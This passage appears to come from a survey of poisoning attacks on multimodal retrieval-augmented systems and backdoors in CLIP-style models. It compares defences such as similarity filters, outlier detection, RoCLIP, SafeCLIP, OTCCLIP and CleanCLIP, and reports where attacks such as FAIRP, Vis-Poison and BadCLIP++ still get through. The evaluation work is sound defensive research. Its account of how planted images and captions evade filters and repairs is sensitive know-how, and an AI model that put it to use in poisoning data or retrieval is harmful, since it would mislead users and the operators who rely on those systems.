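| 100% | SigLIP | 85.3% | 49% to 62% |
| 100% | CLIP | 98.5% | 58% to 69% |
| 75% | UniIR | 62.9% | 30% to 39% |
| 75% | SigLIP | 40.9% | 16% to 19% |
| 75% | CLIP | 80.9% | 47% to 54% |
| 50% | UniIR | 18.1% | 4% |
| 50% | SigLIP | 17.9% | 2% to 4% |
| 50% | CLIP | 27.3% | 8% to 14% |

Pictures built for other questions rank so well when only images count probably because they have the same advantage as the hubs in the previous section. The WebQA questions contain no picture, and ordinary images lie far from all text, but the planted images had moved towards queries that were partly text. There were also many of them, presumably about 3,000 if the researchers transferred the whole set.

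The protection is weaker when the attacker has prepared for the knowledge base. On InfoSeek, the average attack success rate was 89.8% when the retriever compared only images and 77.6% when it weighted images and text equally. Giving images even less weight lowered the rate again, but the retriever also found much less of the genuine evidence.

For attacks on a whole topic, combining the image and text scores even seems to have helped the attacker. The researchers planted 75 pictures, three for each of 25 categories of question. Average success ranged from 29% to 43% across the retrievers when only images counted, and from 42% to 67% when images and text counted equally. An operator therefore can't assume that adding text to the ranking makes every attack harder.

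### Which defences help?

Fact-checking works best against attacks that state false claims in text. Liang and colleagues ran the text through a detector for malicious instructions and then a web-based fact-checker. These checks often blocked MM-PoisonRAG, whose captions state the false claim. They blocked only 41 of the 180 captions (22.78%) generated from Vis-Poison's pictures, because most of those captions contained nothing false.

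Forgery detection did worse. TruFor, a program that looks for signs of image editing, flagged seven of the same 180 pictures. Its average score across all 180 was 0.11, below its default threshold of 0.5. The researchers made the edits with a recent image generator, and TruFor dates from 2023.

Giving the generator the top three images instead of just the first lowered the share of attacker-chosen answers only a little, from 70.6% to 63.1%. The two extra images came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, so they would rarely have shown the right answer. Two genuine images of the same subject might have helped more.

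Paraphrasing the question is a natural defence against an attacker who has prepared for one exact wording. In the *FAIRP* tests, 84.4% of successful attacks still worked after another model had reworded the question. A stronger version, which searches with the original question and three rewordings and then merges the four rankings, lowered the average attack success rate from 77.6% to 60.1%. Rewording may help so little because half of the query is the user's photograph, which stays the same.

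The researchers also tried four ways of processing the planted pictures before storing them. Of 100 attacks that had worked, 93 still worked after JPEG compression, 95 after a slight blur, 96 after a small crop, and 74 after each picture was shrunk to 90% of its size and enlarged again. Lazzaro and colleagues had found mild JPEG compression much more effective against planted search results. One likely reason is that FAIRP changes the pixels more. Its image-quality score implies a typical change of about seven steps on the 255-step colour scale, while the smaller limit in the Collisio tests was four.

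Checking that each caption matches its picture would not stop FAIRP, since its captions are meant to be accurate. The researchers added a step that keeps the caption unchanged while the attack changes the pixels, which raised the share of identical captions from 67.5% to 89.8% in the main experiments. Checking whether a record is relevant to the question looks more promising. A model that compared the retrieved captions with the question could discard a caption about traffic cones when the question is about a grape. Vis-Poison would probably pass that check, because its pictures do show the subject of the question.

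Many search systems already include a similar component, called a reranker, which reorders the first results by relevance. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* studies rerankers in text-only RAG. Reranking greatly weakened earlier attacks, but a new attack that made small changes to the planted text got past it and could remain dangerous with only one planted document. Neither Vis-Poison nor FAIRP was tested against a reranker, so we can only guess whether reranking would help with images.

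### How close are these systems to real ones?

Liang and colleagues modelled their systems on published developer guides, including one for building a question-answering app with Google's Gemini, so the basic designs are realistic. Such systems use automatic captions to find images, then pass the original pictures to the generator. The study also used commercial generators, including GPT-5.4, whereas FAIRP used small open ones.

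The knowledge bases are less realistic. Vis-Poison's edited pictures competed with COCO and Flickr30k photographs of everyday scenes. If someone asks about a rare bird, few pictures in such a collection will compete with an edited picture of that bird. A real encyclopaedia or news archive would probably also hold genuine pictures of it, perhaps including the original that the attacker edited. Edited pictures also ranked first less often in larger collections. With CLIP on COCO, the share that ranked first fell from 88.65% among 1,000 photographs to 74.60% among 10,000 and 66.75% among 30,000. FAIRP's knowledge base is 16 times as large and contains genuine evidence for the questions, so it tests retrieval better.

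FAIRP's weak point is that the attacker needs access to the retriever's image encoder and the captioning model. This is plausible if a company uses public models and the attacker can identify them. When the researchers tested the planted pictures on a different retriever, with images and text weighted equally, one reached the top three results for only 3% of questions. In *One Pic Is All It Takes*, Shereen and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in systems that retrieve pictures of document pages. A single planted page could disrupt answers to any question when the attacker knew the models, but the systems resisted this universal attack when the attacker did not.

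Vis-Poison doesn't need access, but it can attack only questions whose answers are visible. In FAIRP's sample of 1,000 InfoSeek questions, 801 asked about something a picture can't show, such as who made an artwork or when a building went up. For those questions, neither paper describes a method that works well for an attacker who doesn't know the encoder and can't write the caption.

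## Can poisoned training data be filtered, or a poisoned model repaired?

Filtering the data and repairing the model both work against simple false pairs. Yang, He and colleagues removed mismatched pairs before training and, in a separate test, trained a poisoned model further on clean data. With either defence, sheep captions stopped returning aeroplanes and ordinary search worked about as well as before. Backdoor triggers are harder to counter. Image triggers still work almost as well after ordinary training on clean data, and text triggers have partly survived three more elaborate defences.

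### Removing pairs that don't match

A false pair joins a picture to a caption that doesn't describe it, so an unpoisoned CLIP model should give the pair a low similarity. Yang, He and colleagues measured the cosine distance between the picture and caption in every pair of the poisoned Flickr-PASCAL data, using a different version of CLIP from the one they planned to train. The distances centred on about 0.75 for clean pairs and 0.85 for false ones. The researchers dropped every pair above 0.80 and fine-tuned on the rest.

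With the filter, MinRank rose from 2.2 back to 49.6, and Hit@10 fell from 0.936 to 0.016. CLIP scores about 48 and 0.032 on the same kind of caption before any fine-tuning, so the filter removed essentially the whole attack. In ordinary searches, the right picture was in the first ten results for 97.0% of captions, compared with 97.1% for a model trained on clean data. For image queries, the figures were 97.8% and 98.4%.

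The researchers don't report how many clean pairs the filter removed. If both sets of distances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03, which is a guess, the filter would remove about 119 of the 125 poisoned pairs and 4.8% of the clean ones, or roughly 7,700 clean pairs. Losing that many doesn't matter much if the remaining data is enough to train on, and the search scores suggest that it was. But an operator couldn't treat a discarded pair as evidence of an attack, because only 1.5% of the discarded pairs would be poisoned.

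Yang, He and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by checking a random sample of pairs by hand. At a poisoning rate of 0.08%, a sample of 1,000 pairs has a 45% chance of containing no poisoned pairs. The operator would therefore have to set the threshold mostly from accidental mismatches and hope that the attacker's pairs look similar. In *Better Safe than Sorry*, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) object that the right threshold varies between types of attack and is hard to determine in advance.

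### Who checks the checker?

The filter also needs an encoder that the attacker hasn't poisoned. Someone fine-tuning CLIP can use a public model, but someone training the first model on a new kind of data may not have a suitable one. They could instead use the model they are training. In their earlier RoCLIP study, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman tested how well that works.

They trained on a million pairs and scored the data after the first epoch, when the scores of clean and poisoned pairs differed most. They knew which pairs were poisoned, so they could set the cut-off to remove an exact share of the poisoned pairs. The table shows what share of the clean pairs was also removed.

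| Poisoning rate | Clean pairs lost when removing 75% of the poison | When removing 85% | When removing 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 15.7% | 23.3% | 38.1% |
| 0.01% | 44.3% | 62.3% | 87.7% |
| 0.1% | 98.3% | 98.9% | 99.55% |
| 0.5% | 95.8% | 96.3% | 97.1% |

At the two higher rates, the filter does more harm than good. At a rate of 0.1%, removing 75% of the poisoned pairs also removes more than 98% of the clean ones, so the poisoning rate in the remaining data rises to about 1.5%. After one epoch, the model has already learned the false pairs better than most of the genuine ones. Even at the lowest rate, models trained on the filtered data mislabelled more than half of the target photographs (53.84% according to the text, 58.3% according to the table), compared with 93.75% without the filter.

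Public models may also contain backdoors. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* describes an accidental backdoor in the CC3M dataset that was passed on to a popular OpenCLIP model. A model with one such flaw could probably still distinguish an aeroplane from a sheep, but an attacker who knew about the flaw could design pairs that the filter would accept.

### Looking for isolated samples

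The same study offers a detector that doesn't compare the picture with the caption. It relies on the finding that samples with a backdoor trigger sit in unusually empty parts of the embedding space. One of its measures compares the space around a sample with the space around its neighbours:

$$\text{score}(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $q$ is the sample, $N_k(q)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours, and $d_k$ is the distance from a sample to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. If $k$ is 10, and a picture's tenth-nearest neighbour is 0.6 away while each of its ten nearest neighbours has its own tenth-nearest neighbour 0.3 away, the picture scores 2. A picture in an evenly filled area scores about 1.

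The researchers report that such general-purpose outlier detectors find poisoned samples with high accuracy, while several detectors built for backdoors can fail on CLIP. Outlier detection can clean a dataset the size of CC3M in 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, and the operator doesn't need to know the trigger, the target or the poisoning rate.

The study concentrates on triggers in images. A sheep caption attached to an aeroplane photograph is a different problem, because both are ordinary and each may have many close neighbours. The similarity filter is better suited to that attack.

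### Training on data that may be poisoned

An operator with neither a clean encoder nor a clean dataset can change how training uses the captions. RoCLIP keeps a pool of captions from recent training batches, about 2% the size of the dataset. Every third epoch, it pairs each picture with the caption in the pool that is most similar to the picture, instead of the picture's own caption. In the other epochs, it trains on the original pairs. A correctly captioned picture of a dog will usually get another caption about a dog. A dog picture with a false caption about a truck should also get one about a dog, or at least not one about a truck, because early in training the model hasn't yet linked that picture to trucks.

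RoCLIP also crops, flips and recolours the pictures and slightly rewrites the captions. These changes may provide much of its protection. In a smaller test on 100,000 pairs without the pool, they reduced the success rate of false captions from 75% to 12.5% and that of an image trigger from 42.3% to 0.33%. Adding the pool reduced both rates to zero but lowered accuracy on two simple image datasets.

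SafeCLIP, the method in *Better Safe than Sorry*, tries to keep the poison out of contrastive training between images and texts from the start. It has three stages:

1. For five epochs, it trains each encoder separately, on pictures alone or texts alone. Dog pictures move towards other dog pictures, and truck captions towards other truck captions.
2. It trains once on all the pairs at a very low learning rate, just enough to link the large groups of pictures and texts without learning the individual false pairs.
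3. It puts the pairs with the highest similarity in a "safe" set and continues ordinary training on those. The rest stay in a "risky" set, where pictures and texts still train separately. After each epoch, the safe set grows by 1% of the data.

SafeCLIP's first safe set held only 11.4% of a million pairs from CC3M, and its poisoning rate was 0.000375%, down from 0.05% in the full data. Leaving out the single epoch at a low learning rate, or running it twice, let far more poisoned pairs into the set, so the separation depends on fairly precise timing. SafeCLIP increases training time by about 30%.

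A newer method, OTCCLIP, also replaces captions but compares pictures and texts in more detail. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, argue that a single embedding for a whole picture can miss the detail that gives a false pair away. Their method compares patches of the picture with individual words and finds the cheapest way to match them all:

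$$\min_{T}\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}\,(1-s_{uv})$$

Here $s_{uv}$ is the similarity between patch $u$ and word $v$, and $T_{uv}$ is how much of the patch's weight goes to that word. Every patch must give away all its weight, and every word must receive a fixed amount. (The full method adds a term that makes the calculation faster.)

Suppose a picture has one patch showing a dog and one showing grass, each with a weight of one half. The dog patch has a similarity of 0.8 to the word "dog", the grass patch has a similarity of 0.7 to "grass", and the wrong pairs have a similarity of 0.1. The cost is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.25. If "plane" replaces "dog", with a similarity of 0.1 to both patches, the cost rises to 0.60. The grass still matches, but "plane" must receive half of the weight even though it matches neither patch.

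### What do these defences cost?

The table gives each method's own results, along with results for CleanCLIP, a repair method explained below. Accuracy is the share of ImageNet pictures that the model labels correctly without further training.

| Defence | Training pairs | Attack and poisoning rate | Attack success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP | 1 million | False captions for single photographs, 0.005% | 93.75% → 12.5% | 9.6% → 6.6% |
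| SafeCLIP | 3 million | False captions for single photographs, 0.05% | 93.75% → 0% | 19.4% → 18.2% |
| OTCCLIP | 1 million | False captions for single photographs, 0.5% | 93.75% → 0% | 9.6% → 10.5% |
| CleanCLIP | 3 million | Visible patch in the image, 0.05% | 99.94% → 10.46% | 19.1% → 18.1% |

All of these scores are for classification. A defence that stops a photograph from getting the wrong label may still leave it ranked high enough to appear on the first page of a search.

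RoCLIP has done worse in later papers than in the one that introduced it. To resist higher poisoning rates, it has to replace captions every second epoch, which cut accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image set from 34.9% to 21.3%. Its developers reported that no attacks succeeded with that setting at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. When Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested RoCLIP at what seems to be the same rate, 56.25% of attacks succeeded. They may have trained it for longer than the recommended 24 epochs, and longer training is known to make RoCLIP easier to poison. In *Better Safe than Sorry*, RoCLIP trained on the full CC3M dataset reached 5.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 19.4% for an undefended model.

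SafeCLIP's developers say it can't separate most poisoned pairs from clean ones when 0.5% of the training pairs are poisoned. In the OTCCLIP tests, SafeCLIP still limited attack success to 6.25% on a million CC3M pairs, but 25% of attacks succeeded on COCO. OTCCLIP had the best results in both tests, although 6.25% of attacks still succeeded on COCO.

OTCCLIP's advantage in ordinary accuracy is less certain. Zhang, Gao and colleagues report the same accuracy figures for RoCLIP as the original RoCLIP paper, and several of their figures for SafeCLIP match the SafeCLIP paper. They therefore seem to be comparing models trained under different conditions and at different poisoning rates. OTCCLIP also needs more computing time because it repeatedly solves the matching problem.

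### Repairing a model after the damage

The simplest way to repair a poisoned model is to train it further on clean data. Yang, He and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned Flickr-PASCAL model on Visual Genome, and Hit@10 for aeroplanes fell from 0.936 to 0.032 within 50 steps. That is 6,400 pairs at their stated batch size of 128, or 12,800 at a batch size of 256, which better fits the 2,110 steps per epoch they report. These results suggest that undoing this attack takes far less clean data than the original training used, although *Better Safe than Sorry* criticises this repair for needing as much.

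In ordinary search on Flickr-PASCAL, the share of captions with the right picture in the first ten results was 1.7 percentage points lower for the repaired model than for the clean one. On COCO it was 10.9 points higher, presumably because the repaired model had learned from half a million more image-text pairs.

The repair depends on the learning rate. After five epochs, the results were:

| Learning rate | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 | MinRank |
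|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.000 | 0.024 | 0.048 | 41.7 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 76.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.136 | 0.384 | 0.472 | 89.2 |

Yang, He and colleagues treat the last row as a weaker defence that leaves part of the attack in place. The result could also mean that the high learning rate broke the model. A random ranking of this gallery would put an aeroplane in the first ten results about 40% of the time, close to the 47.2% in the table. The MinRank of 89.2 is far worse than the chance level of about 18, so many sheep captions must have had no aeroplane near the top. Testing ordinary search at this learning rate would show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't include such a test.

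### Why the same repair fails on triggers

In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) found that further training on clean pairs barely weakened a visible image trigger. They poisoned a model with 1,500 marked pictures among three million pairs, then fine-tuned it on 100,000 clean pairs. The trigger's success rate fell from 99.94% to 99.8%.

The difference probably arises because the clean data contains many genuine pictures of sheep, which can correct a false pairing, but no pictures with the attacker's mark.

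CleanCLIP adds a second task to the repair, training the image encoder to place each picture close to an altered copy of itself and the text encoder to do the same with captions. This makes each encoder rely on the content of its input rather than on links learned from the other medium. With both tasks, the trigger's success rate fell to 10.46%. The second task alone cut it to 0.9%, but ordinary accuracy dropped from 19.1% to 13.1% because the pictures and captions became less well aligned.

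Bansal and colleagues also measured CleanCLIP's effect on the embeddings, using another trigger blended faintly into the whole picture. The distances they report between embeddings of pictures with and without the trigger correspond to an average cosine similarity of 0.19 in the poisoned model, 0.72 after CleanCLIP and 0.80 in a model that had never seen the trigger. In the poisoned model's embeddings, the trigger had largely replaced the content of the picture.

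CleanCLIP works less well when clean data is scarce or unsuitable. With 10,000 clean pairs, the visible-patch attack still succeeded 53% of the time. With clean pairs from COCO instead of CC3M, ordinary accuracy fell to about 15%. The repair was also tested on a much stronger model, OpenAI's CLIP with a trigger added through fine-tuning, where it cut the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 17% and accuracy from 58.4% to 57%. Using CleanCLIP's two training tasks from the start on poisoned data failed to prevent the visible-patch attack, which still succeeded 90.7% of the time.

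Bansal and colleagues removed triggers almost completely by training the image encoder on 50,000 labelled pictures. That suits a classifier but could harm a search engine, because the text encoder stays the same and may no longer match the image encoder.

### Text attacks under defence

Yao and colleagues tested RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and CleanCLIP against their tailored captions, and they measured search results for the trigger attacks. The table shows the results on CC3M, with attack success in classification in the first two rows.

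| Attack | Measure | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph, borrowed captions | Attack success | 62.50% | 33.33% | 25.00% | 45.83% |
| One photograph, tailored captions | Attack success | 95.83% | 70.83% | 64.17% | 75.00% |
| Word trigger, tailored captions | Hit@1 | 92.66% | 48.21% | 29.72% | 90.66% |
| | Hit@10 | 100% | 97.74% | 67.73% | 99.44% |
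| Sentence trigger, tailored captions | Hit@1 | 98.68% | 91.15% | 60.96% | 86.63% |
| | Hit@10 | 100% | 99.62% | 82.53% | 100% |

SafeCLIP was the most effective of the three in every row. Even with SafeCLIP, a query with the word trigger returned one of the attacker's boats in the first ten results about two-thirds of the time, compared with 5.84% without an attack. RoCLIP roughly halved the word trigger's Hit@1 but barely changed its Hit@10, so a user who looked at all ten results would see one of the attacker's boats about as often as without the defense.

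CleanCLIP had cut the success of image triggers by about 90 percentage points, but it lowered the word trigger's Hit@1 by only two points. This may be because cropping and recolouring a picture can damage a visual mark, while swapping or deleting a few words often leaves a text trigger intact. Yao and colleagues did not investigate this.

The attack's reported success rate against SafeCLIP, 64.17%, doesn't match a single run on 24 photographs, where 15 successes would give 62.50% and 16 would give 66.67%. It does match 77 successes across five runs of 24, but the paper doesn't mention repeated runs. It could also be a misprint for 54.17%, which would be 13 photographs. Under either explanation, the attack still worked on more than half of its targets.

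SafeCLIP's developers had reported that no attacks using borrowed captions succeeded in their main tests, and that only 6.25% did in one test at twice the poisoning rate. Yao and colleagues found a success rate of 25%. Training length may explain part of the difference, since Yao and colleagues trained for ten epochs and SafeCLIP's developers for 48. The safe set grows by 1% per epoch, so a model trained for ten epochs learns from only a small part of the data. It's hard to say whether the shorter training makes the defence look better or worse, especially as the paper doesn't give the defended models' ordinary accuracy.

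### Would the simple filter catch tailored captions?

Yao and colleagues didn't test the similarity filter. The only extra defence in their appendix is ONION, which ignores the picture.

The filter might work well against tailored captions, because they describe the false class rather than the photograph, so their cosine distance should be just as suspicious as a borrowed caption's. The trigger attacks have the same weakness, because they attach captions about other things to pictures of boats. On noisy web data, though, the filter would discard more genuine pairs, since many genuine captions there also describe their pictures badly.

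An attacker who expects the filter can use captions that are mostly true. In one attack that Bansal and colleagues tested, the marked pictures show bananas and keep their original captions. The model learns to associate the mark with bananas, and the attacker can then put the mark on other pictures. One detector looks for pairs that the model learns unusually easily. It found 64.66% of the poisoned samples when the captions were false, but only three of 1,500 when they were true. A similarity filter would also have no basis for removing the pairs with true captions.

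CleanCLIP reduced that attack's success from 83.58% to 11.08%, so repairing a model can undo some poisoning that a filter misses. But BadCLIP++, which adds a phrase about the target to an otherwise accurate caption, survived fine-tuning on clean COCO data. Yao and colleagues suggest checking whether each thing a caption mentions is visible in the picture. This could expose the phrase BadCLIP++ adds, but not a marked picture of a banana with a true caption.
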